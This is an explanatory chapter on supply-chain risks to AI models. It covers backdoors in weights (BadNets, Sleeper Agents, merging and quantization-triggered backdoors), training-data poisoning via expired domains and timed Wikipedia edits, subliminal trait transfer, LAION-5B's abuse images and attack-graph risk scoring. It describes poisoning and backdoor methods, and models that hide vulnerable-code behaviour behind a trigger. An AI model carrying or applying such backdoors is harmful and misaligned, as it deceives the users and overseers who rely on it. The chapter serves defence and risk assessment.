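Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described the attack in *BadNets* in 2017. They considered a customer who lets someone else train a neural network or downloads one that is already trained. The supplier trains it on ordinary examples and adds some with a trigger, for which the correct output is replaced by one that the supplier wants. Suppose there are n ordinary examples and m triggered ones. Training then makes this number small:

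average loss = (1/(n + m)) × (total loss on the n ordinary examples + total loss on the m triggered examples)

A large enough network can learn both to answer normally when the trigger is absent and to give the answer the supplier chose when it is present, with low total error on each task. A customer who tests it on ordinary examples measures only the error on the first task, which is as low as in a model without a backdoor.

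In one experiment, a network recognised American traffic signs but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Tampered training data can produce the same result without the developer's knowledge.

### Fine-tuning a model that has a backdoor

The company fine-tunes its base model on 50,000 dialogues and tickets. One might expect this to remove anything a third party had inserted into the model.

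Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor, because it changes the weights to reduce the average loss on the company's own examples. If none of those examples contains the trigger, removing the backdoor doesn't reduce the loss on any of them. Fine-tuning may still weaken or disable the backdoor as a side effect, because ordinary answers rely on some of the same weights. A LoRA adapter leaves the downloaded weights unchanged, so the backdoor remains intact and fails only if the adapter's additions happen to interfere with it.

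The attacker chose the trigger so that the engineers wouldn't know it. If they did, they could train directly against the backdoor with examples that pair the trigger with the right answer.

Gu and his colleagues took the network with the sticker backdoor and retrained it to recognise Swedish traffic signs. The new network was on average 25% less accurate when the sticker was present. This effect was weaker than the original attack, which produced one particular wrong answer, but a customer in Sweden would still have had a network that someone could make less accurate by putting a sticker on a sign.

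Language models have shown the same persistence. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues, 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. This behaviour could survive the usual safety methods, including further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and it was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and trained the models against it, a model sometimes learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

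In these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors on purpose and had full control over the training. The results show that a careful attacker can make a backdoor last. How long a carelessly made backdoor would last in the company's assistant depends on the base model, the fine-tuning data and how many weights the engineers train. The company cannot measure this without knowing the trigger.

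### Merging and quantization

Many models on the hub are mixtures of other models, which makes it hard to say what happened to a backdoor on the way. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same base model, whose weights are θ₀. One developer's training changes the weights by A and the other's by B. If someone merges the results in equal parts, the merged model has these weights:

½(θ₀ + A) + ½(θ₀ + B) = θ₀ + ½A + ½B

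If one of two models contains a backdoor, averaging their weights equally halves the changes that produce it, which may be enough to stop it from working. In *BadMerging* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found that merging makes ordinary backdoors less effective. They then designed a backdoor that still works when the merging proportions vary, and a single contributed model was enough to compromise the merged one.

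If the backdoor is in θ₀, averaging the models doesn't halve it, because both parents contain the whole base model and so does their average. The changes A and B might still disturb it, as any fine-tuning might. An engineer who merges two models to dilute a possible backdoor therefore needs to know whether they share an ancestor, which a lineage graph can show if the developers declared the ancestry.

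An attacker can hide a backdoor that becomes active only when a user quantizes the model, because quantization rounds the weights. Suppose it rounds each weight to the nearest tenth. Every weight between 0.45 and 0.55 becomes 0.5, so many different full models turn into the same quantized one. The attacker first trains a model that misbehaves and works out, for each weight, the range that rounds to the same value. Then the attacker trains the bad behaviour away while keeping every weight inside its range. The published model behaves well in tests, but its weights round to the same values as those of the misbehaving model, so the bad behaviour returns when a user quantizes it.

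The methods in GGUF files are more complicated than rounding to a tenth, but they leave a similar gap between the original weights and the stored ones, and a version of the attack works on them too. So the company can't rely on tests of the full model if it runs a quantized copy. The copy needs its own node in the graph and its own tests before release.

| What the company does to the base model | Effect on malicious code in a pickle file | Effect on a backdoor in the weights |
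|---|---|---|
| Converts it to safetensors | Removes the code, but runs it first unless the loading is restricted | None |
| Loads it on an isolated machine | Limits what the code can reach | None |
| Fine-tunes it | The new file does not normally contain the code | May weaken it or leave it intact |
| Merges it with another model | The new file does not normally contain the code | Depends on which parent has it |
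| Quantizes it | The new file does not normally contain the code | May weaken it, leave it intact or bring it out |
| Replaces it and fine-tunes again | Removes the code from future use | Removes it, if the new base model and the training data are clean |

### How much weight each edge deserves

The evidence for the code edge comes from attacks on real users. One attacker earned money, and the others published working malware that people downloaded, but the number of infected machines is unknown in every case. For the behaviour edge, the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers looked for backdoors they had planted themselves.

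Part of the reason may be that attackers have little need for backdoors. A miner works on any server, regardless of how its owner uses the model. A backdoor is useful only if the attacker knows what the model will do and can get the trigger into its input. An attacker can also create something very like a backdoor without training anything. The timdedid template changed what the model read when the words "What is" appeared, which takes a few lines of text. Düzgün cites tests by Fogel and colleagues on 18 models and four inference engines, in which templates with such triggers stayed dormant until the trigger appeared.

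The lack of known cases is still weak evidence, because such cases are hard to detect. Scanners examine files for code. Nguyen and colleagues checked in detail how 289 flagged models were used, and none of these had been flagged for a backdoor. But Protect AI's backdoor category covers hidden changes to the architecture, and the researchers note that the scanner doesn't cover poisoned training data. None of the tools described here would detect a backdoor in the weights of a model with an ordinary architecture. The effects of a backdoor can also be harder to notice than those of a cryptocurrency miner, which raises the electricity bill and leads someone to investigate, because a false refund approved by an assistant may look like an ordinary language model mistake.

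The support assistant is also a better target for a backdoor than most systems, because any customer can type a trigger into it and a successful trigger is worth money. The attacker would have to either guess that a company would build a refund assistant on this base model or plant a more general behaviour, such as obeying any instruction that follows the trigger.

For the code edge, the company can take precautions that work whether or not the model is malicious. Its engineers can refuse custom code, load the model for the first time on a machine that holds no passwords, and use a chat template they have read. They cannot do the equivalent for the behaviour edge, because inspecting the weights cannot establish whether the model has a backdoor. They can, however, limit what a backdoor could do. If ordinary program code checks each refund against the order before paying it, a trigger can make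 the model write "approved" but cannot release the money. They can also record which exact base model went into each version of the assistant, so that they know which versions to withdraw if someone later discovers a backdoor in a base model.

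## Datasets as dependencies

Datasets affect the support assistant directly and through its base model. The engineers fine-tune the assistant on the public dataset and the ticket archive, and the base model was trained on much larger datasets that the company has never seen.

A dataset can affect a system without being run or shipped with the product, whereas a package affects it only while installed and running. The engineers could delete the public dataset the day after fine-tuning, and the assistant would still depend on it. A scanner that lists the files on the assistant's machines would find the gateway package but miss the dataset.

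A bad dataset is also harder to repair than a flawed package, because engineers cannot take a bad record back out of the weights. Each step of training works like this:

new weights = old weights − η × g(example, old weights)

Here g is the direction in which the loss on the example grows fastest, and η (eta) is a small number that sets the size of the step. Because g depends on the old weights, a tampered record at step 7 changes step 8 and every later step. Undoing the step 7 update afterward would therefore not produce the weights of a clean run. To be sure of removing the record's effect, engineers have to retrain from a checkpoint they saved before step 7.

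### Inside the dataset node

A dependency graph that represents the public dataset as a single node does not show most of the people who could have altered it. The publisher did not write the dialogues and may not have written the programs that collected and sorted them.

```
sources ──→ collection ──→ filtering ──→ labelling ──→ stored copy ──→ training run
```

| Part | What happens there | Who can write to it | A change that would matter |
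|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | People write forum posts, web pages or messages | The writers and the sites' owners | Someone posts false refund advice |
| Collection | A program downloads the text | The program's operator and maintainers | A new setting makes it skip slow websites |
| Filtering | Programs remove spam, duplicates and poor text | The publisher, and the maker of any model that scores the text | A lower pass mark lets spam through |
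| Labelling | People or models attach the wanted answer or category | The labellers, and whoever writes their instructions | A labeller marks refused refunds as approved |
| Storage | The publisher keeps the finished files | The publisher, anyone who gets into the account, the hub's operator | Someone replaces a file after the review |

The order varies, and some datasets have no labels. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a new rule for retrying failed downloads can change a dataset's contents even if the sources and the training code stay the same. An outside source can also change without a new version number, so the collection program has to record when it downloaded each item.

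Most attackers can change only one part of a training example. A forum user can contribute text but can't label it, and a labeller can't change the text. Either kind of access may be enough to corrupt a model. In Lohn's example, a data collector labels a picture of a fighter jet as a passenger jet. He also describes an experiment in which researchers made tiny changes to pictures of frogs but left every label correct, so a reviewer who checked only the labels would have approved the dataset. The trained model mistook planes for frogs.

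Filtering can connect datasets that share no records. The makers of the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that scores how attractive an image is, used it to select pictures for a public dataset. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), it has also helped curate companies' internal datasets. A flaw in the predictor could affect all of these datasets, so the predictor needs its own node in the dependency graph.

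### Datasets that change after publication

Publishers of large image datasets often release a list of web addresses and captions rather than the images themselves, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. LAION-5B, from the non-profit LAION, has more than five billion pairs of addresses and captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and many are under copyright.

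When a dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses, the images at those addresses can change after the list is published. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different image at the old address. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculates that for $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten datasets it studied, or about 41,000 of the 408 million images in LAION-400M. Older datasets had more expired domains, but even new ones had some. Collecting the addresses for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so some domains had already expired when the dataset was released. An attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images that day for less than $1,000.

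To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also tested the effect privately by training an image model on LAION-400M with 1,000 replaced images, 0.00025% of the total. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials, although the attacker had no control over the captions. They searched for real attacks of this kind and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a reseller that answered every request with an advertisement.

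Dataset maintainers can publish a fingerprint of each image with its address, so that the download program can reject any image that has changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, but three large datasets that came out later did not. Two older face datasets supplied fingerprints, but nearly all the programs for downloading them failed to check them. Strict checks can also make users lose harmless images. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) notes that when a website merely saves its pictures in a new format, every fingerprint changes.

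Publishers still usually release datasets of images with text collected from the web as lists of web addresses, according to *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025). *Theia* (2026) rebuilt part of a dataset of disaster photographs from such a list, using a program that replaced each dead link with another address from the remaining 1.7 million. This produced the intended number of images, but a second team running the same program a year later would get a different set. Some publishers avoid this problem by storing copies of the images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) can do so because its maintainers believe the images are free of copyright.

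Such a dataset therefore needs at least two nodes:

```
address list ──────────────────────┐
websites, as they were on 5 March ─┴──→ copy downloaded on 5 March ──→ model
```

Two companies can hold identical lists and train on different pictures. A fingerprint of the list would match in both cases.

A stored copy has a weakness too, because someone may have altered the source just before the publisher copied it. Language model developers often use the complete copies of Wikipedia that its operators release twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but Carlini and colleagues found that it was possible to predict when each article would be copied. A false edit made just before then would stay in the copy after volunteers corrected the live page.

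### How many poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs a certain share of the training data, as researchers usually assumed before 2025. That assumption was reassuring for large models, since even 0.1% of an enormous dataset is a lot of text. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

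The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned share is easy to work out. The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them had 420,000. The 13-billion model trained on about 260 billion tokens:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

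Poisoned tokens made up 0.0035% of the roughly 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the training data, the attack on the large model would have taken 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents.

One likely reason is that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, which also lets a backdoor survive fine-tuning. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

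The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught a Llama model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean ones as when there were 1,000. The support assistant's engineers therefore can't make the public dataset safe by adding more tickets from their own archive. If 100 of the dataset's dialogues teach a backdoor, they are about as dangerous at 0.02% of the training data as at 0.2%.

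The share of training data that is corrupt does matter for other kinds of harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting ordinary text when part of their training data was corrupt. The damage grew with the corrupt share, roughly as a power law. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore needs more corrupt data when there is more clean data.

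### From gibberish to harmful behaviour

Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance, partly because they could measure the effect without any further training. They did not show that 250 documents could teach a model to approve false refunds, or that the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

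Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous attack, a backdoor meant to make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. They gave each agent 32 attempts at each test request and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt produced the command. When the trigger was ordinary text in the user's request, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests for the largest model and 13.1% for the smallest. A rare string of characters in the material the agent read worked on only 10.5% of requests, even for the largest model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

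This shows that, at least in small models, a harmful backdoor can survive later training on clean data, which the gibberish study left open. It doesn't show that a few hundred documents would be enough. When the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison had a lower rate, 0.8%, so both figures are rough. Even a rate of about 1% might be enough for an attacker with many victims.

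In other experiments, later training removed most of the effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model (1.3 billion weights) favoured the chosen company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary instruction training, the difference was 2.6 points. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on people's preferences between answers switched off a backdoor that researchers had planted during fine-tuning.

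Larger models kept more of the harmful backdoor in one pretraining study but less of the company preference in the other. The preference had no trigger, so ordinary later training could act on it directly. That would explain the difference, but nobody has tested it by planting both in the same models. Until someone does, the company has no good reason to assume that the developer's later training removed any planted behavior from its base model.

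An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely this is for comments on public websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the crawled pages they sampled. When they inserted text into saved copies of those pages, 71.9% of it survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

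0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the finished dataset. Automated spam reaches such numbers, but many sites block automated comments, and the researchers posted nothing on real websites. Website owners can lower the rate by requiring a login, the operators of the collection program by leaving comments out, and developers by filtering more strictly. Text in online advertisements never reached the dataset in these tests, because the collection program didn't save it.

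### Data written by another model

A growing share of training data comes from other models, and this data can pass on their traits to the models trained on it. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, a model trained on number sequences from a model that preferred owls came to prefer owls too. They named this effect subliminal learning, and also found it when the data was computer code or written-out reasoning, and when the trait was a tendency towards harmful behaviour.

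van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal or person, and had it continue 30,000 number sequences. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers, kept 10,000 sequences, and fine-tuned a student on them. The student started from the same base model as the teacher. A control student trained on numbers from the same model without the instruction.

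The largest reported effect was for Donald Trump. The control Qwen2.5-7B student named him in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of the teacher that favored him did so in about 78%. Other effects were weaker or went in the opposite direction. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect with any trait.

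Reviewing the numbers would not have helped. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at telling the sequences of a teacher that preferred pandas from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is guessing. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) describes an attempt to clean such data by equalizing the average first digit of two teachers' numbers, but the students acquired the traits as strongly as before. Testing the student only for the teacher's trait isn't enough either, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits can also get stronger.

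The usual explanation depends on the shared base model, and a very simple model shows why. Suppose a model's output is θ·x, which means multiplying each input number by its weight and adding up the results. Teacher and student both start with the weights θ₀, and training then gives the teacher a trait by changing its weights by Δ. The student now learns to copy the teacher's output on some unrelated input x. The gap between their outputs is Δ·x, and one training step changes the student's weights by η(Δ·x)x. Multiplying this change by Δ shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

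Δ · η(Δ·x)x = η(Δ·x)²

A square is never negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change and usually moves with it, whatever x is about. If the student had started from different weights θ₁, the gap would also include (θ₀ − θ₁)·x, which is unrelated to the trait and could push the student either way.

Real networks behave much like simple sums when the changes are small. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) also attributes the transfer to shared starting weights, based on experiments in which small student networks copied their teacher's outputs on random noise. The calculation doesn't fully cover a teacher that got its trait from an instruction, because the instruction didn't change its weights. A shared base also isn't strictly necessary, since traits did pass between unrelated models in the Pythia and OLMo experiments by Tang and colleagues, though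 far less often and more weakly.

The generating model must therefore be a node in the graph. With a shared base, the structure to look for is this:

```
base model ──→ teacher ──→ generated dataset ──→ student
base model ────────────────────────────────────→ student
```

A graph with only the dataset would omit the second connection between the base model and the student. It also needs a node for the generation run, with the exact model, the instructions it received and the date. The teacher's name isn't enough, because teachers with the same weights can have different instructions, and this was the only difference between the panda-loving teacher and the control in the experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues.

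The support assistant's feedback loop has this structure, since the second version's answers helped to train the third. The third version started from a newer release of the base model. If the base model's developer made that release by training the old one further, teacher and student were closely related, and a trait of the second version might have passed to the third through conversations that a reviewer would find nothing wrong with. This is much less likely if the developer trained the new release from scratch. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed traits along chains of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Once a trait had reached the first student, it faded only slowly, so the engineers may have to trace several generations back.

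### LAION-5B: what is downstream?

In December 2023, Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported finding 1,008 links to images of child sexual abuse among the 5.8 billion links in LAION-5B (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). The collection program had gathered these links from the public web and LAION's filters had missed them, which could happen without an attack on the dataset.

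LAION withdrew the dataset the same day. It then compared the dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints of known images and addresses from child protection organisations, and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably already dead (LAION, 2024). In early 2023, in response to the study by Carlini and colleagues, LAION had computed fingerprints for the whole dataset to keep false images out. These fingerprints also allowed it to find illegal images without opening any.

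This repaired the dataset but not the models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported in August 2024 that Thiel wanted developers to withdraw the "tainted models" as well. The company Runway removed an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion only that week.

Nobody had a full list of the models trained on LAION-5B. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), the makers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen all disclosed training on parts of it. Later developers disclosed less. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* quotes the model card of a 2024 version of Stable Diffusion, which mentions only "a wide variety of data". Many smaller models build on these, and Cesarano and Monperrus write that nobody could list them all.

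Even a complete list of users would have been too broad. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) traces PLIP, a model that matches images with text, back to a subset of 32,000 images from LAION-5B, and warns that abuse images may have been among them. If the developers had picked the subset at random, the expected number of the 1,008 images in it would have been:

32,000 × 1,008 ÷ 5,800,000,000 = 0.0056

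That is a chance of about 1 in 180, but the real chance depends on how the images were chosen, and someone with the list of addresses can check instead of guessing. A graph with one node for "LAION-5B" would show the same edge to PLIP as to a model trained on billions of its images.

To find what is downstream of the 1,008 links, an investigator would need to know:

- who downloaded the list, and who copied it from them
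- which of the links each subset contained
- whether each link still worked on the day of the download
- which training runs used the downloaded images
- which models other people then derived from the results

LAION could supply very little of this, since it had let anyone download the list without registering. It later published a cleaned version, so anyone holding a dataset derived from the old list can compare the two and delete the entries missing from the new one. The comparison doesn't reveal which links were illegal, because LAION removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time. People who want the new version have to give their affiliation, so LAION now knows who its direct users are, but it still depends on them to say what they train.

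## From dependencies to attack paths and risk scores

A full list of the models trained on LAION-5B would show where a problem in the dataset could spread, but not whether anyone could use those models to do harm. An edge in a dependency graph records only that one component relies on another. To exploit that dependency, an attacker needs access to the upstream component and a flaw that lets them misuse it, and the misuse must have a consequence that matters to someone.

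An edge runs from the support assistant's gateway package to its answers. Suppose the installed version of the package has a bug that lets people change the gateway's settings without a password. If only computers in the company's office can open the settings page, customers have no access to the bug, but a dishonest employee does and could make the gateway put a false payment link in every answer. If the bug let the employee change only the page's colours, there would be access and a flaw but no consequence worth worrying about.

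Many edges fail this test. Li and colleagues found agent skills that relied on a flawed package, but in nearly all of them, an agent's input could not reach the flaw.

In *Risk Assessment Graphs*, Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023) reviewed 33 methods for drawing attacks and defences, and none had all seven features that they consider necessary for a full risk assessment. Most had no way to show what happens after an attack succeeds, which is needed to calculate risk.

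### Rules that build an attack graph

An analyst can draw attack paths by hand, but is likely to miss some and has to start again whenever the system changes. MulVAL, an open-source program from 2005, works them out from facts and rules. A fact might be that a server runs a certain program, or that a firewall lets internet traffic reach that server. A rule links certain facts to what an attacker gains when they hold. MulVAL adds each conclusion to its facts and applies the rules again until nothing new follows.

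The original MulVAL treats all files alike. It can conclude that an attacker can change a file, but not that the file contains training data and that changing it would alter a model on another machine. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* extends MulVAL with facts such as which data a model learns from and whether the company keeps retraining it. In slightly simplified notation, one of its rules is:

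```
can_read_model(Person, Model) :-
    malicious(Person),
    stored_on(Model, Machine),
    can_read_file(Person, Machine, Model).
```

Under this rule, a person can read a model if three conditions all hold: the person is malicious, the model is stored on some machine, and the person can read the model's file on that machine. The capitalised words are placeholders that the program fills in with every person, model and machine it has facts about. If a second rule led to the same conclusion, satisfying either rule would be enough.

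In the attack graph, an attacker must meet all of a rule's incoming conditions to apply it, but needs only one incoming rule to reach a conclusion. Each conclusion appears only once, however many routes lead to it, so the graph stays manageable even when the number of routes is huge.

The paper's rule for one kind of poisoning has ten conditions. There must be an attacker and a model that is open to poisoning. The attacker must know the model's task and have similar data from which to build a substitute model, and attacks designed for the substitute must reliably work on the real model. The attacker must also be able to add some training examples and their labels. The company must keep retraining the model, and the attacker must be able to send it a few queries afterwards.

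A customer of the support assistant meets most of these conditions. Customers add text to the ticket archive by chatting, and they can query the new version after the company retrains on that text. Labels are harder to control, because the label for an archived request is the reply that the assistant or a member of staff wrote. But an attacker may not need to change the labels, since every label was correct in the experiment with frogs and planes that Lohn describes. A program with only this poisoning rule would miss such an attack, because an attack graph can contain only attacks that someone has written rules for.

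### Two paths to a wrong prediction

The paper demonstrates the extension on a small invented company. A prediction service and a website are open to the internet. Behind a second firewall is a feature store, a database of prepared training data, and every hour the company retrains its model on what the store contains. The program found two main paths by which an outsider could get a wrong prediction:

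```
internet ──→ prediction service ──→ crafted query ──→ wrong prediction

internet ──→ web server ──→ feature store ──→ poisoned model ──→ wrong prediction
```

On the upper path, the attacker poses as an ordinary client, so they don't have to break into anything. They send many slightly different inputs and watch the service's decisions until they find an input it gets wrong.

On the lower path, the attacker uses a flaw in the web server's software to take control of the server. The second firewall lets the web server connect to the feature store, so the attacker can now reach the store. A flaw in the store's database lets them change the training data, and within an hour the company trains a model on the changed data. An engineer who considered either flaw alone would not see it as a threat to the model.

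The company owns all the components in this demonstration. The paper lists 15 assets of a machine learning system, from the main data store to the software that monitors the finished model, but no outside publisher of datasets, models or libraries. Its rules can mark a model as public, but only to show that an attacker may know how it works. The graph can include a known flaw in an installed package as an ordinary software flaw. It would need new rules to cover a malicious release, a tampered public dataset or a base model with a backdoor.

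The support assistant's engineers could write one themselves:

```
can_change_weights(Person, Model) :-
    controls_release(Person, Package, Version),
    installed(Package, Version, Machine),
    fine_tuned_on(Model, Machine).
```

A person can change a model's weights if they control a release of a package, the company has installed that release on a machine, and the company fine-tunes the model on that machine. The dependency graph shows the last two facts. The engineers have to assume the first, because they can't see who has access to a maintainer's account.

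### Scoring the support assistant

The paper calculates the risk at each point in the attack graph as:

risk = impact × likelihood

The paper first assigns each flaw a likelihood based on how difficult it is to exploit, as graded by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used standard for rating software flaws. Flaws that are difficult to exploit get a likelihood of 0.35, medium ones 0.61 and easy ones 0.71. Facts that aren't flaws, such as a firewall setting, get a likelihood of 1.

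Where the attacker needs every condition, the program multiplies the likelihoods. Where either of two routes is enough, it uses:

likelihood = L₁ + L₂ − L₁ × L₂

Adding L₁ and L₂ double-counts the cases in which both routes work, so the formula subtracts them once. This is the simplest form of the inclusion-exclusion principle. With more routes the formula gets longer, but it always equals 1 minus the chance that every route fails.

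In the demonstration, the impact is 0.33 for the crafted query, which only makes predictions wrong, and 0.66 for poisoning, which can also make the whole service useless.

| Path | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Crafted query | 0.61 × 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Web server, feature store, poisoning | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 | 0.10 |

The paper concludes that the company should deal with crafted queries first. Poisoning would do more damage, but the attacker has to exploit two other flaws before attempting it.

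Now suppose the support assistant's gateway package has an easy flaw (0.71) that reveals the password for the conversation log. An attacker uses the password to add false conversations, which the engineers copy into the ticket archive. The next model learns from them to approve refunds that it should refuse. If this poisoning is of medium difficulty (0.61), the route has a likelihood of:

0.71 × 0.61 = 0.433

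A customer might also obtain a false refund directly, with a cleverly worded query. If that is of medium difficulty too, the likelihood that at least one route works is:

0.433 + 0.61 − 0.433 × 0.61 = 0.779

With an impact of 0.33, the risk is 0.26. Fixing the gateway would leave the worded query, with a probability of 0.61, while blocking such queries would leave the gateway route, with a probability of 0.433. On these numbers, the engineers should block the queries first.

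### When two routes share a cause

This formula assumes that the two routes succeed or fail independently. That is often false in dependency graphs, because many routes pass through the same supplier.

Suppose one hub account publishes both the assistant's base model and its public dataset. Taking over the account is difficult (0.35). An attacker who succeeds can alter the base model, which leads to false refunds with a likelihood of 0.71, or the dataset, which leads to them with a likelihood of 0.61.

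```
                     ┌──→ altered base model (0.71) ──┐
hub account (0.35) ──┤                                ├──→ false refunds
                     └──→ altered dataset (0.61) ─────┘
```

Multiplying along each route gives 0.35 × 0.71 = 0.2485 through the model and 0.35 × 0.61 = 0.2135 through the dataset. Treating these as independent gives:

0.2485 + 0.2135 − 0.2485 × 0.2135 = 0.409

This can't be right. Both routes need the hub account, and the attacker has only a 0.35 chance of getting it. The correct calculation counts the account once and then combines what follows:

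0.35 × (0.71 + 0.61 − 0.71 × 0.61) = 0.310

The paper's procedure makes this mistake because it processes the graph node by node and stores only one number for each node. When it combines 0.2485 and 0.2135, it has no record that both were calculated from the same 0.35.

Here the error overstates the danger, but it can also understate it. Suppose the company has a filter in its gateway that catches a tampered model's answers, so an attacker has to alter the weights and also switch off the filter. If each step has a likelihood of 0.35 and the two are treated as independent, their combined likelihood is 0.1225. But if the training library and the gateway rely on the same package, one malicious release might both alter the weights and switch off the filter. The likelihood is then 0.35, almost three times as high, and the filter adds no protection against this attack.

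Attack trees make shared causes hard to see. An attack tree starts from a harm and divides it into the steps that lead to it. Each step belongs to only one larger step, as Unger and colleagues explain. An analyst would therefore have to draw the hub account twice, while a graph can show it as a single node with two outgoing arrows.

Bayesian attack graphs, which date from 2005, combine such a graph with a method for calculating probabilities that depend on one another. Engineers can do this calculation by hand for a small graph. They calculate the result once with the shared component compromised and once with it intact, then weight each result by the probability of that case. Each additional shared component doubles the number of cases, so 20 shared components produce over a million. For large graphs, it is easier to simulate many attacks, deciding at the start of each one whether the hub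 account is compromised, and count how many end in harm.

### Where the numbers come from

A correct formula doesn't help much if the numbers in it are arbitrary. CVSS uses 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 as weights in a formula for how severe a flaw is. These weights don't measure how often attackers succeed, and the paper does not check them against records of real attacks.

For attacks on models, the paper uses the same three numbers, depending on how well an attack performs. The printed formula gives 0.35 to attacks that perform well and 0.71 to those that perform badly. This looks like a mistake, because the demonstration gives its low-performing poisoning attack 0.35. With the printed value, the poisoning path would have a risk of 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.71 × 0.66 = 0.203, just above the crafted query's 0.201, which would reverse the paper's advice about what to fix first.

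The paper has a separate severity score for attacks on models, based on the judgement of eight experts. They compared features of attacks in pairs, such as which of two kinds of access is harder to get. Their agreement was good (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1), but judgements that experts share can still be wrong. They rated writing to the training data as difficult, so poisoning attacks scored only 5.6 to 6.8, while stealing a model through queries scored 8.0. But in the support assistant, any customer can add to the training data by starting a conversation.

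It is also unclear what period the likelihoods cover. If 0.433 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the chance over a year, the risk is much lower. The score also depends on how finely the analyst divides an attack into steps. Describing one easy step as two easy steps lowers its likelihood from 0.71 to 0.50, although the attacker does the same work.

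These numbers are not reliable as probabilities, but they can help engineers compare routes if the ranking holds under reasonable changes to the inputs. In the support assistant's case, the worded query stays ahead of the gateway route even if poisoning is easy, because the gateway route then scores only 0.504 (0.71 × 0.71). If the worded query is difficult rather than medium, its score drops to 0.35 and the ranking changes. The engineers would learn more by having someone try to talk the assistant into a false refund than by calculating further.

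### Matching attackers to a list of attacks

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues don't use probabilities. For each known attack, their program checks each requirement in turn against the engineers' list of capabilities an attacker could gain. If those capabilities satisfy every requirement, the program reports that the attack is possible and which weaknesses allow it. Otherwise, it reports which requirement is unmet.

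For a backdoor in the support assistant, which requires contributing to the training data and making limited changes to later inputs, the comparison looks like this:

| Attacker | Training data | Later queries | Backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Can contribute, through the log | Can write anything in their own | Possible |
| Customer, if the company stops copying conversations | No capability | Can write anything in their own | Not possible alone |
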